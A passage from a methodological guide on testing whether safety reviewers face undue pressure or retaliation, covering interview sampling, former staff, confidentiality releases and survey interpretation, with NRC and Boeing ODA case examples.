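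The three methods work best together, as long as the tester keeps each method's results separate. In a review function of 120 people, the traced concerns might involve 12. The tester interviews all 12 and draws 30 of the other 108 at random, spread across the teams. The company receives one alphabetical list of 42 names, so it cannot tell which came from the files. Later, the tester adds eight people whom interviewees recommended.

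If three of the 30 randomly chosen people report pressure, the best estimate for the 108 is 10%, or about 11 people, although the true share could plausibly be from about 2% to 27%. The tester should not include the other 20 interviewees in this estimate, because they were more likely than average to know of a problem. The NRC's communication plan for a site also invites people to contact the assessors if they want to talk. These volunteers can provide important evidence, but the tester should leave them out of the estimate too.

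When a tester sorts notes from 50 interviews, the record of how they chose each person can get lost. In *Review of Information Contained in Transcripts*, an NRC memo on interviews at the Salem and Hope Creek nuclear plants in New Jersey, Wingfield (2004) explains that he copied or paraphrased the key points from the transcripts under five issue headings. A tester who does this should also mark each point with how they found the interviewee. They may then discover that all the complaints about one manager come from a single chain of referrals.

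### Contractors and recent transfers

The tester should ask for a list of everyone who worked in the review function at any time in the period under test, with the dates they joined and left. A roster of current staff omits anyone who has since left the team. A roster dated April would list the engineer from the relay example under her new team, so a sample drawn from the quality department would not include her.

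People who moved out of the function may speak more freely than those who stayed, since they no longer depend on its managers. Some may also have been promoted for being cooperative. The tester should interview all recent transfers if there are few, and otherwise at least anyone who moved within a few months of a disputed finding.

Contractors are easy to overlook because they may not be on the company's payroll. The tester can find them in suppliers' invoices, building pass records and computer accounts. A company can end a contractor's work by not renewing the contract, and it may not have to give a reason. The contractor's own employer may also want to keep the customer happy, so the pressure can come from two companies. Interviewing only permanent employees would miss this pressure, particularly where contractors do much of the inspection or testing.

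### Why former staff matter

Pressure can drive people to leave, and interviewing the entire current team will then miss them. If two of the three pressured people in the example have left, interviewing all current staff at a candour rate of one half has a 50% chance of detecting the pressure, instead of 87.5%. If the tester also writes to everyone who has left, and half of them agree to an interview, the chance rises to 72%, assuming that the two pressured leavers are as likely to agree as the others and as candid as current staff.

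According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, serious mismanagement at Salem and Hope Creek came to light through a manager whom the company had dismissed, allegedly for voicing safety concerns. Three independent assessments then confirmed the problems. A random sample of current staff could not have included this manager. The NRC (2004) wrote in internal questions and answers that she had worked directly for the former chief nuclear officer, had access to virtually everyone on site and had recorded some of her conversations there. The NRC's first interviews indicated that senior managers had exerted significant production pressure in a number of instances. In a later letter, the NRC explained that the information from her and others, together with its own inspections, had led it to review the work environment at the site.

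One such case cannot show how often leavers know something important. It also cannot show how many would answer a letter from a tester, because she took her allegations to the NRC herself.

Former staff can also help identify drift, because people who left before a standard slipped may remember the earlier one. For example, they may recall that a reviewer's objection used to stop a delivery until someone had answered it.

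### Finding everyone who left

Under the NRC's sampling guidance, assessors draw names from organisational rosters. A tester has to build a separate list of former staff and, as with current staff, should not rely on the company's suggestions, for the same reasons. The list should cover people who resigned, retired, lost their jobs or finished a contract. The tester can reasonably start with departures in the past two years, and extend the period to five if the organisation charts show signs of gradual change.

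The personnel department can supply a list of former staff from the payroll. The tester can compile a second list from the names on old review reports, organisation charts and meeting minutes, leaving out anyone who still works at the company. Comparing the two lists gives an idea of how many people are missing from both.

For example, suppose the payroll list has 18 leavers and the list from old documents has 12, with ten names on both, so the tester has found 20 different people. The payroll list contains ten of the 12 people in the documents, or 83%. If it also contains 83% of all leavers, there are about 22 leavers (18 ÷ 0.83), and one or two are still missing. This assumes that being on one list does not affect a person's chance of being on the other. A contractor who stayed for six weeks may be on neither, in which case more leavers are missing than this estimate suggests.

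The tester should record each former employee's leaving date, last manager, stated reason for leaving and any agreement they signed. If about 20 people have left, the tester can contact them all. If hundreds have, the tester should contact everyone who left within a few months of a disputed finding and a random sample of the rest. The tester should write to them directly and not tell the company who replied.

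Some former staff will consider how others who spoke up were treated before they agree to talk. Before a public meeting about the Salem and Hope Creek nuclear plants in December 2004, the Union of Concerned Scientists accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of treating current and former workers unjustly after they had risked much to make safety allegations. Someone who has heard such an accusation may not answer a letter from the regulator.

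### Grievance, loyalty and old memories

Former staff are no longer afraid of losing their jobs, but other things can bias their accounts. Someone dismissed for poor work may sincerely believe that the dismissal was retaliation, or may want revenge. Others who left on good terms may play down what they saw because they hope to return, need a reference, own shares in the company or now work for one of its suppliers.

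These motives also influence who replies, which can make undue pressure look more or less common than it was. Suppose five of 20 leavers, or 25%, experienced it. If four of the five reply because they are angry, along with six of the other 15, 40% of respondents report pressure. If a severance agreement deters all but one of the five, and nine of the others reply, only 10% report it. The response rate is 50% in both cases.

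The tester can at least give a range for the share of leavers who were pressured. If ten of 20 leavers reply and four of them truthfully report pressure, the true share is at least 20% (four of 20). It could be as high as 70% if all ten who did not reply were also pressured. The tester should publish the number of leavers identified, reached and interviewed, so that readers can work out the range themselves. It also helps to compare those who replied with those who didn't. If nobody from one manager's team replied, the tester should try to reach them another way.

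The tester should not discard a former employee's account because that person has a grievance. The tester should ask for details that records or other people can confirm, such as the date of a meeting, who attended and what changed in the report afterwards. If the edit history shows that change on that day, the person's anger matters little. Accounts from former staff who remain loyal need the same checks. A former manager who insists that nobody ever softened a conclusion may not have seen the drafts.

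Later events can also bias what people remember, as the NRC's guidance on studying past events warns. A reviewer who lost her job in June may now remember a routine question in March as the start of a campaign against her. Dated emails and calendar entries help correct this, and the tester should give more weight to details the leaver wrote down at the time. The tester should also note how old each account is, because a three-year-old story about a manager who has since left is weak evidence about the company today.

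### What the company should release in writing

Many former staff have signed agreements that limit what they can say. A confidentiality clause forbids them to disclose company information, and a non-disparagement clause forbids them to criticise the company. If a former employee breaks the agreement, it may let the company reclaim severance pay or cancel shares. The law may protect people who talk to a regulator despite such clauses, but it may give less protection to those who talk to a private auditor. Many people won't know which rules apply to them and will stay silent.

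Before contacting anyone, the tester should therefore obtain a written release from the company. Someone with the authority to bind the company and its subsidiaries should sign it, and a lawyer who knows the relevant employment law should check it. It should:

- cover all current and former employees and contractors, so that nobody has to ask for permission by name;
- suspend confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses for anything they tell the tester about reviews, findings and the treatment of reviewers;
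- suspend any duty to tell the company about the interview before or after it happens;
- promise that the company will not sue, reclaim money, cancel shares or give a worse reference because someone took part;
- let the tester use the information in a report and pass it to a regulator;
- allow each person covered to enforce it, and prevent the company from withdrawing it for interviews that have already taken place.

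The central sentence could be as short as "No agreement with the company prevents you from answering the assessor's questions, and the company will not penalise you for doing so." The tester should send the full release to every former employee with the invitation, because a release they never see will not reassure them.

The company can release interviewees from their confidentiality duties to it, but it cannot waive its customers' rights or laws on state secrets, and it may want to keep its lawyers' advice confidential. It should define these exceptions narrowly, because an exception for "commercially sensitive information" could cover nearly every safety finding that delayed a product. Contractors may also need a release from their own employer.

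A company may refuse to sign a waiver releasing former staff from restrictive terms, or may offer to release them one at a time on request. Individual release is not much better, because anyone who asks for it reveals to the company that they want to talk. In either case, the tester should report how many former staff signed restrictive terms. If eight out of ten decline an interview, and seven of those eight could lose their severance pay by talking, their refusals are hard to interpret.

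## Holding interviews in which staff can speak freely

A reviewer who has been pressured must decide whether to tell an interviewer they don't know. The interviewer cannot change what happened to the last person who complained, but can largely control who finds out about the interview and what they learn. Once the list of interviewees is complete, limiting this information is the main way to increase the share who speak candidly.

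### From the invitation to the notes

The tester should send the same message directly to each person. It should explain who is paying for the work, how the tester chose the names and who else will be in the room. It should also say that nobody has to take part and that an interview doesn't replace any other way of complaining. The NRC's directive on differing professional opinions gives its staff a comparable assurance that they keep their right to go to the inspector general or Congress whether or not they use the internal process.

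Senior managers will know that interviews are happening, but they don't need the timetable. The tester should make the appointments personally, because a manager's assistant or a shared calendar would reveal who is going and when. Even if the tester interviews the whole team, people will guess that a reviewer who stays for two hours when colleagues took 40 minutes had a lot to say. Every slot should be equally long, with an offer to continue on another day. A hired room outside the company, or a video call on the interviewee's own computer, is better than a meeting room on the reviewers' floor.

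No manager or company lawyer should attend the interviews. Few employees will describe pressure from a manager in front of that manager's colleagues, and a company lawyer acts for the company, whose interests may conflict with the employee's. If the company insists on having one present, the tester should disclose this in the report and give very little weight to an absence of complaints. Interviewees may bring their own lawyer or a union representative, as long as the choice is their own.

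The interviewer should promise only what they can deliver. "Everything you tell me is confidential" is usually untrue, because a court may order a private tester to hand over notes, and a tester who hears of an immediate danger to the public has to tell someone. An honest version would be: "I won't tell the company what you said, and I'll do my best to write the report so that people can't recognise you. A court could order me to hand over my notes. If you describe an immediate danger, I'll have to report it, and I'll try to talk to you first." Interviewees need to hear this before the first question, while they can still decide what to leave out.

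Interviewers who work for a public agency also have to consider freedom of information law. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request federal records, but an agency may withhold personal information if releasing it would clearly be an unwarranted invasion of privacy. The NRC relied on this exemption in 2018 to withhold some results of a staff survey. It argued that its promise of confidentiality strengthened the respondents' privacy interest, and that disclosure would make staff less candid in future surveys. The requester could still have challenged the decision in federal court, so an agency's interviewer cannot guarantee confidentiality.

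A second interviewer can take notes and may notice things the first misses. The notes should carry a code number instead of a name, and the tester should keep the list linking the two separately, outside the company's systems. When a contractor ran focus groups among the NRC's staff in 2010, the agency required it to destroy its notes and recruitment papers once the NRC had accepted the report. This protects participants, but nobody can later check the report against what people said. The tester could instead destroy the list of names early and keep the coded notes for a fixed period in case of a dispute. They should set both dates before the interviews begin, because destroying notes after someone has demanded them may be illegal.

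### How NRC inspectors conduct interviews

The NRC inspectors who read a plant's recent allegations and employee concerns also interview staff, under the same inspection procedure, number 93100. The head of an NRC regional office decides when to use the procedure, and a draft revision that the NRC marked up over the 2021 text lists three triggers:

- someone has raised a concern about the work environment, for example in an allegation, and the NRC wants to follow it up;
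- the plant has a known problem of this kind, in which case inspectors can return until the company has resolved it;
- another inspection has revealed a weakness in safety culture that the company had missed, and inspectors have doubts about its remedy.

The inspectors individually interview the people involved in the original concern, their managers, a few randomly chosen colleagues from the same and other groups, and the manager of the plant's employee concerns programme. They also hold focus groups of eight to 12 people from one work group, and meet supervisors separately. The draft allows about 30 minutes for an interview and 60 for a group. It has about 15 standard questions, so asking them all in an interview would leave about two minutes for each answer. That may be enough to learn whether a problem exists, but someone describing months of pressure needs at least an hour.

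How inspectors handle a report of retaliation depends on what the employee wants. They use most of what they hear only in aggregate, to judge the work environment. An employee who wants the NRC to respond to a particular case has to make an allegation, which the agency handles separately under its *Management of Allegations* (2024). If this comes up in a focus group, the inspectors ask the person to contact them privately and provide a phone number. They do not investigate the allegation themselves unless a review board directs them to.

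Before it investigates an allegation of retaliation, the NRC looks for facts suggesting that the employee raised a concern, that the employer harmed the employee, that the people responsible knew about the concern, and that the concern was at least part of the reason. In the three years before 2018, the agency received an average of 150 such allegations a year and investigated about 40. An interviewer who hears of possible retaliation should therefore ask about all four points, particularly who knew of the concern and when. A private tester has no allegation programme, so they should give the employee a list of the authorities that can act and their deadlines for complaints, which may be as short as a few months.

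### Asking about past events

The NRC's inspectors ask mainly about things that have happened, such as whether anyone received a negative response after reporting a problem, whether a recent event could have discouraged people from reporting, and whether the company has left a logged concern unresolved. They also ask which groups have worked a lot of overtime, since this can make people reluctant to raise problems. A tester can adapt these questions for a review team.

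| Question about willingness | Question about an event | Where to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would you report a serious defect? | What was the last serious defect you found, and what did you do about it? | Worksheets and the tracking system |
| Do managers welcome bad news? | How did your manager react the last time you delivered some? | Emails and the next appraisal |
| Can you reach your own conclusions? | When did someone last ask you to change a draft, and why? | The draft's edit history |
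| Would you go over your manager's head? | Have you or a colleague done so, and who found out? | Calendars and messages |

Staff who are asked whether they would be willing to report a problem have to predict what they would do, perhaps in a situation they have never faced. The right answer is also obvious. A quality inspector can hardly admit that they would hide a serious defect, because reporting defects is their job. An account of a past event contains dates, names and documents that the tester can check, and the interviewee can give it without admitting to being afraid.

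Questions about events can miss people who were too frightened to act. None of the 115 participants in the NRC's focus groups had ever filed a differing professional opinion, a formal challenge to an agency position, so asking what happened after they filed one would have revealed nothing. The tester should therefore also ask staff whether they ever kept a finding to themselves, and why.

Many of the NRC's questions begin with whether the employee is "aware of" an incident, which makes it easy to say no and move on. Starting with something routine, such as "Take me through the last review you finished", and asking about disagreements as they come up is better. A tester following up a particular concern should ask about similar events without giving details that could identify the person who raised it, as the NRC tells its inspectors to do.

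### Individual interviews or focus groups

In a focus group, the tester can see whether people share a belief. If one participant says that raising objections slows promotion, others may nod, add examples or disagree. In the NRC's groups, the moderator and note-taker treated such reactions as part of their data. People may also remember an incident once a colleague mentions something similar.

In a focus group, everyone hears who said what, and the moderator cannot stop participants from repeating it. The NRC's contractor promised not to give the agency any names, yet its moderator's guide included introductions by first name, office and job title. A reviewer might say that deadlines are too short, but is unlikely to say that a manager ordered a finding dropped when two of that manager's staff are at the table. Participants also influence one another, so agreement among six people in a group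 is weaker evidence than the same account from six people interviewed separately.

Separating people by rank makes it somewhat easier for them to speak freely. Favouritism in performance ratings came up as a main concern in every NRC group except the one for branch chiefs. If each group had included a branch chief, the other participants might have kept quiet about it.

An assessment can use both individual interviews and focus groups. The *Independent Third-Party Nuclear Safety Culture Assessment* (2023) surveyed a reactor's staff, then used the results to write questions for 23 individual interviews and 14 focus groups. Within a review team, focus groups are suitable only for less sensitive topics, such as workload or the quality of the tracking system.

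### What the NRC's own staff reported

*Nuclear Regulatory Commission Employee Focus Groups*, a contractor's report for the NRC, describes how the agency followed up a 2009 staff survey. The survey results were good overall, and the focus groups were meant to explain the weaker ones. The contractor invited 876 people from complete staff lists; 535 did not reply, 222 declined and 115 (13%) attended. They met in 20 groups, 12 at headquarters and eight in the regional offices, on NRC premises and during working hours. Union representatives sat in on ten of the groups. Each session lasted about two hours, and the discussion guide set aside 15 minutes of that for openness and disagreement with management.

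Most participants spoke well of their direct managers and felt able to take immediate concerns to them. They were much warier of the formal channels: the differing professional opinion, the non-concurrence (a refusal to agree to a document, with reasons) and the Open Door Policy, under which staff can take a problem to a more senior manager. Some thought that using these channels could damage a career. One who had used the Open Door Policy recalled his manager telling him to "never do that again, talk to me first". Another objected that the people who made a decision also reviewed formal challenges to it.

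A separate focus group report from the NRC's Region IV office in Texas, quoted in Lochbaum's *NRC and Safety Culture* (2014), contains a more serious finding. Some employees had complained about their supervisor to a more senior manager. In every case that participants described, the senior manager told the supervisor, who promptly confronted the employee. A tester who read only the policy would have concluded that staff could safely bypass their supervisor, so testers also need to ask employees who have done so what happened next.

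The contractor warned that its results did not represent the whole staff, and because 87% of those invited did not take part, the results could be too negative or too positive. *Study of Reprisal and Chilling Effect for Raising Mission-Related Concerns* (Pedersen, 2018) used broader evidence. It combined years of staff surveys with complaint data, feedback from employees who had used the formal channels, and the views of a group drawn from several NRC offices. The NRC released a redacted copy that June with its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018).

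In surveys of NRC staff, the share who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, though it had not changed significantly since 2009. But 20% had heard of someone getting a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view. About 15% were unwilling to use the two formal dissent processes, and 82% of those gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. By contrast, the offices that handle complaints seemed to have received only about five reports of reprisal in three years.

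Many employees may have heard about the same few cases, so these figures do not show how common reprisal was. The all-staff surveys could not show this either, because they had never asked employees whether they had experienced reprisal themselves. Pedersen concluded that the data did not prove that reprisal was pervasive or that the NRC had a chilled work environment. However, when 20% or more of a nuclear plant's employees fear retaliation, the NRC has historically treated this as a possible reason for the company's managers to act. Pedersen estimated that about 20% of the NRC's own staff believed speaking up could lead to reprisal, which is close to that threshold.

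The NRC's executive director decided to act on seven of the study's nine proposals. He did not take up an annual award or a panel to check proposed personnel actions for signs of retaliation before they took effect. The panel was probably the proposal most likely to prevent a reprisal. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*, the agency had proposed new survey questions and planned a month-long campaign in April 2019 to promote its dissent programmes. It also intended to create a neutral fact-finding process for claims of retaliation, but had not yet decided how it would work. The next staff survey was delayed from the 2019 financial year to 2020.

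The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommended scaling the response to a differing view according to its importance for safety, so that disputes do not use up too many resources. This is sensible if the manager whose decision is in dispute is not the one who judges that importance.

### Reporting findings without identifying people

Leaving out names is rarely enough to protect people in a small team. Suppose a report on a team of 30 quotes "a woman who tests relays and joined in 2024". If a third of the team are women, a fifth test relays and a third joined that year, and these traits are unrelated, the expected number of people who fit is 30 × 1/3 × 1/5 × 1/3, or about 0.7, so the description may well identify her.

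The NRC's contractor handled attribution fairly well. It attributed one remark, that people who challenge things "are not likely to last long at NRC", to a member of a technical group in one of the regions. The four regional technical groups had about 21 participants in total, but two of the groups apparently had only three each, so naming the region might have narrowed the possible speakers to three people.

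Statistics can also reveal what individuals said. Before releasing Pedersen's study, the NRC removed the answers of employees who had filed formal dissents, because few people had filed one and many of their names were public. The NRC argued that if "all" of them gave the same answer, readers would know what each had said. Lochbaum obtained an unredacted page and objected that it identified nobody. But he also worked out from figures such as 11% and 22% that nine people had probably answered in 2013. The 2016 results were all either 100% or 0%, so a reader who knew who had replied that year could have learned their answers.

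The NRC was right about the risk, but it protected respondents only from outside readers, since all NRC staff could read the full study in an electronic library. The agency replied that employees must follow its rules on sensitive information, but those rules only stop them from publishing the figures. The people best placed to punish a dissenter are usually inside the organisation, so the tester should write every version of a report as if the interviewee's manager will read it.

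The safest approach is to base the published finding on documents. If an interviewee says that a manager lowers severity ratings without evidence, the tester can look for such cases in the tracking system and report that "in three of 40 reviews, managers lowered a severity rating without recording a reason." The tester should ask for all 40 files, as with any other request for records. If no document exists, the tester can paraphrase the account, leave out the exact date and job, and combine it with similar accounts. The interviewee should see the passage before publication, since they may notice a detail that colleagues would recognise. If only one person could have known the facts, the tester should leave them out unless that person agrees to take the risk.

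### Detecting coaching, absences and reprisals

A company may tell its staff that interviews are taking place and that they are free to talk, but it should not suggest answers. The tester should ask every interviewee whether anyone discussed the interview with them beforehand, and what that person said. The tester can also request any briefing the company sent out, and ask interviewees for specific examples, because someone who has learned to say that "management always listens" may struggle to describe an occasion when it did.

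If several people use the same unusual phrase, the tester should look for it in the company's policies, posters and training materials, which NRC inspectors read as part of their procedure. A phrase from a safety course that everyone took two years ago is harmless. If the phrase first appears in an email sent the week before the interviews, the tester should ask who wrote the email and why. The tester should also check the interview notes, because interviewees may be repeating the interviewer's wording.

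Most absences from interviews have ordinary causes, but the tester should check whether they cluster in one team. Suppose that five of 30 reviewers miss their interviews, and four of them belong to the same manager's team of six. If absences were random, at least four of the five would come from that team about once in 390 times. The team may have been busy with an urgent job, which its work records would show. If the records show no such job, the tester should contact the absentees privately, offer an evening call and ask whether anyone discouraged them from attending.

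Reprisals may come months after an interview, often as an appraisal or a transfer. Before the interviews, the tester should record everyone's rating, pay, duties and manager, and tell the company that they will check these again. They should contact the interviewees after about three months and again after the next appraisals. The NRC's inspector general made a similar check in 2010 and found several employees whose ratings had fallen in the period right after they filed a non-concurrence, but could not establish that the filing was the cause.

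Comparing the later ratings of interviewed reviewers with those of colleagues who were not interviewed would help, although small numbers make the result less conclusive. If the tester interviewed ten of 30 reviewers, and ratings later fell for four of those ten but only two of the other 20, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 8% of the time. The tester should then read the appraisals of all six and ask the managers who wrote them what had changed in each person's work. If the tester interviewed the whole team, the only available comparison is with the team's ratings from earlier years.

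## Surveying a whole review unit, with Boeing as the example

An anonymous survey of the whole unit can estimate how common the problems described in interviews are. Boeing's unit is a useful example because the company, the FAA and an expert panel have all asked its members about pressure and got different results.

### How Boeing employees approve aircraft for the FAA

The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every new design and every finished aircraft, so it delegates much of the work to manufacturers under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). According to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, Boeing received its first authorisations in 2009, and more than 1,000 of its employees now approve designs, witness tests, inspect parts and do administrative work on the FAA's behalf. Aviation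 Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* reports that manufacturers' units routinely handle more than 90% of the certification work on large airliners.

While performing one of these functions, a unit member is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. But Boeing still pays unit members and decides whether to promote them. They often check the work of company engineers who are trying to get a design approved, and a refusal can delay those engineers' project.

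*Sec. 183.57 Responsibilities of an ODA Holder*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the company to give unit members enough authority and to prevent conflicting duties and other interference from affecting their FAA work. In 2020, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which also makes it unlawful for individual supervisors at manufacturers of transport aircraft to interfere with a unit member's authorised work, whether by threats and harassment or by assigning duties that conflict with it. The Act also requires the FAA to appoint advisers whom unit members at the largest manufacturers can contact directly.

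The FAA had already accused Boeing managers of interference at the 787 plant in South Carolina, and in August 2020 it proposed $1.25 million in penalties (FAA, 2020). Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020) lists the allegations: managers pressed staff to inspect an aircraft before it was ready, harassed them to work faster and threatened to replace them. Boeing also allegedly refused to interview a "highly qualified manager" for a promotion because that manager had reported undue pressure. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay about $1.2 million to settle the case.

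### What 32 interviews can support

From May to July 2021, the FAA interviewed 32 Boeing employees who worked on the agency's behalf. Levin reports in *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* that 35% of them raised concerns about conflicts of interest and a lack of independence. One interviewee said that design engineers "don't listen and keep pushing". In a 19 August letter to Boeing, Ian Won, acting head of the FAA office that oversees the company, wrote that Boeing's culture appeared to make it harder for unit members to communicate openly with the FAA. He also thought the company's structure strongly influenced how it appointed and managed them.

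Boeing replied that it took the matter "with the utmost seriousness". According to Stars and Stripes, it referred the findings for internal review and again told managers that it expected them to respect the unit's independence.

The number of people behind the 35% is slightly uncertain. Aviacionaldia's *FAA probing whether Boeing employees being pressured* (2021) gives it as 11, but this looks like the reporter's own arithmetic. Neither 11 out of 32 (34.4%) nor 12 out of 32 (37.5%) rounds to 35%, though 11 out of 31 would if one interviewee did not answer the question. A tester can avoid this uncertainty by publishing the counts with the percentages.

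If the count was 11 and the FAA chose the 32 at random, a 95% Wilson interval gives the plausible range for the whole unit. It contains every true share *p* that satisfies

|11/32 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/32)

The interval includes every possible true share *p* that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, 34.4%. At the lower limit, *p* = 20.4%, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points, and 1.96 times that is 14 points, the distance from 20.4% to 34.4%. The upper limit, found the same way, is 51.7%. The interval therefore runs from about 20% to 52%, or roughly 290 to 720 people in a unit of 1,400.

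Nobody appears to have published how the FAA chose the 32 interviewees, and Levin noted that it was unclear how representative they were. If the FAA picked people whose names had come up in complaints, the share in the whole unit could be well below 20%. The interval also doesn't account for interviewees who came under pressure but didn't report it. Still, several unit members described a similar problem in separate interviews, which was reason enough to ask the rest of the unit.

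Won wrote that the concerns needed "an objective review and further fact finding". Stars and Stripes reported a plan for an anonymous survey of all 1,400 people in the unit, but Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues* called the survey only a potential step. No response rate or results from an FAA survey of the whole unit appear to be public. The published figures come from a survey that Boeing commissioned the following year.

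### The survey that Boeing commissioned

Boeing hired Integrity Lab, a firm founded by Harvard Business School professor Eugene Soltes, to survey the unit. In May 2022, the firm sent about 1,000 unit members 26 questions it had worked on with the FAA, and 71% responded. Soltes considered this rate high, since similar surveys typically get 30% to 40%.

According to the summary Boeing released, 13.9% of respondents had encountered interference or thought they had, and 24.1% had some concern about retaliation if they reported it. About 49% thought interference was becoming less of a problem, 6% thought it was getting worse, and the rest had seen no change.

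| Year | Who asked | Who answered | Pressure or lack of independence | Fear of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Boeing | Number not published | About a third worried about interference and the consequences of reporting it | Included in the same figure |
| 2019 | Boeing | About 600 of 1,000 | 40.1% or 44%, depending on the news report | 37.1% |
| 2021 | FAA, in interviews | 32 of about 1,400 | 35% | No figure published |
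| 2022 | Integrity Lab, for Boeing | About 710 of 1,000 | 13.9% | 24.1% |

More respondents feared retaliation in 2022 than had experienced interference, so at least about 10% of them, or some 70 people, feared retaliation without having experienced interference themselves. They may have seen what happened to a colleague, or remembered the years before the MAX crashes. In *Boeing reports safety oversight improved, though some engineers remain wary*, Soltes told Gates that respondents who saw interference as a problem mostly cited past examples, which he took as a sign of "lingering doubt" about whether the culture had changed.

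Soltes also pointed out that in similar surveys of large multinationals, about 20% of employees report fearing retaliation. This is a weak defence of Boeing's 24%, because most employees of a multinational do not sign off on aircraft safety on a regulator's behalf. At US nuclear plants, the NRC has treated about the same percentage as a possible reason for managers to act. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA safety engineer, called Boeing's figure "a terrible result".

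#### Could the people who didn't respond change the result?

The share of the whole unit that had met interference could be anywhere from about 10% (71% × 13.9%), if none of the 29% who did not respond had met it, to 39%, if all of them had. The same calculation for 2019, using a 60% response rate and the 40.1% figure, gives a range of 24% to 64%. The ranges overlap, so in principle the true share may not have fallen at all.

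But non-response alone is unlikely to explain the fall. If the true share was 30% in both years, only about 15% of non-respondents would have faced interference in 2019, compared with 40% of respondents. In 2022 the pattern would have to reverse, with 69% of non-respondents and 14% of respondents facing interference. Changes in the questions, the people in the unit or the way managers behaved are all more plausible explanations.

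The tester should also check the denominator of the response rate. The FAA counted about 1,400 people in 2021, and Integrity Lab sent its survey to about 1,000 the next year. The unit may have shrunk, or the FAA may have included employees who support unit members but don't sign on the FAA's behalf. If Integrity Lab left out 400 people who should have received the survey, the response rate was 51% instead of 71%.

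### Why a company's survey and a regulator's may disagree

If the 32 people the FAA interviewed were a random sample, the interviews would be consistent with a true rate between 20% and 52%. The 13.9% from 2022 is below that range, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but the two figures measure different things.

The FAA's 35% covered conflicts of interest and other experiences that suggested a lack of independence, while the 13.9% covered only interference. A unit member can have a conflict of interest without anyone pressuring them. The Herald's *FAA says Boeing is appointing people lacking expertise to oversee airplane certification* describes another complaint to Boeing, in which the FAA objected that the panels assessing candidates for the unit often included the candidate's own manager. An engineer appointed this way might report a conflict of interest but no interference.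 A survey of unit members would also miss engineers who objected so often that their managers never put them forward.

Interviewers can ask follow-up questions and find a problem in an answer that would have been a plain "no" on a form. The interviews and the survey were also nearly a year apart, and Boeing was reorganising the unit during that time.

Employees may answer differently depending on who runs the survey, but it is hard to predict how. Some will suspect that a company survey can be traced to them and play down what they have seen. Others may be more guarded with a regulator that can fine their employer, or may exaggerate because the regulator is their best hope of getting something changed. A company also has an interest in emphasising improvement. Boeing released only a summary of its results, so outsiders cannot compare sites or check how the questions were worded.

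In a large unit, a tester can measure this effect directly by splitting the staff into two random halves. The company sends the questions to one half, and the regulator sends the same questions to the other. If 350 people respond in each half, and 14% report pressure to the company but 22% to the regulator, the gap of eight percentage points is larger than chance would normally produce. This shows that the sender influences the answers, though it doesn't prove that the higher figure is correct. With 15 people in each half, only a very large gap would be informative.

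### What the expert panel found

The 2020 Act also required an expert panel to examine safety at companies with an FAA delegation to design and build large airliners. The panel, which included specialists from NASA, worked from March 2023 to February 2024. It reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and the results of seven surveys by Boeing and two unions. Over 11 weeks, it held more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees, each lasting at least an hour. The Boeing interviews covered six company locations, and some were held by video.

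The panel had access to people at every level, from the production line to the board, but Boeing arranged the logistics of the interviews. Some interviewees said the company's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. What the lawyers said isn't public, so it may have been a harmless explanation of the interviewees' rights or a warning to be careful. Panel members signed confidentiality agreements with Boeing and the FAA, which kept proprietary information out of their report.

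The panel concluded that Boeing's restructuring had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. In 2021 Boeing moved management of the unit away from its design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise the unit's members. Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2022) describes further changes meant to put leaders with regulatory experience where they could support those members.

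The panel found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through pay and the ranking that determines whom the company furloughs. The supervisors who controlled engineers' pay and careers were involved in Boeing's annual audit of the engineers' FAA work. Some unit members told the panel that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or gave them assignments they had not asked for.

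The reorganisation was also incomplete. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones. The written procedures described the previous structure.

The panel asked Boeing for measurements showing whether its efforts to protect the unit's decisions were working, and received none. Survey results like those from 2019 and 2022 provide some evidence, but Boeing had about 20 initiatives under way at once, and one figure for the whole unit can't show which of them helped. To find out, the company would have needed to introduce a change at some sites before others and compare survey answers between the two groups.

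A survey that asks only about Boeing managers could easily miss some of the problems the panel found. FAA employees described Boeing and FAA managers reaching agreements that overruled unit members and the FAA's own oversight team without consulting them. A survey should therefore also ask about pressure from the regulator.

The panel described its assessment as primarily qualitative. Its findings on retaliation refer to "some" unit members without giving counts, and its report does not explain how it chose the interviewees. The 250 interviews are therefore good evidence that certain problems existed and of how they worked, but they cannot provide a percentage to compare with the 13.9%.

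Boeing says it strictly prohibits retaliation. ArcaMax's *Boeing retaliated against its own engineers working for FAA, union says* reports that the engineers' union, SPEEA, disputed this in 2024, citing the treatment of two unit members. In 2022, the year of the survey, the two had insisted that Boeing re-evaluate earlier engineering calculations for the 777 and 787. SPEEA (2024) claimed that both then received damaging performance reviews, and that Boeing would not show the union the report on the case that it had given to the FAA. The union's account is not neutral, because it was representing one of the engineers in an appeal, but a tester could check the dates of the objection and the reviews.

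### New penalties and renewed delegation

In 2022, the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years instead of the usual five. In a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell quoted the conditions Won had set. The FAA would review improvements on interference and independence, among other things, and expected to verify that they were effective before the next renewal. Cantwell also noted that the Transportation Department's inspector general had counted 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had reported to the FAA.

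In May 2025 the FAA renewed the authorisation for another three years. It had "observed improvements in most areas", according to Aviacionaldia's *FAA extends program allowing Boeing to perform certain tasks* (2025). The quoted phrase does not specify whether independence was one of those areas.

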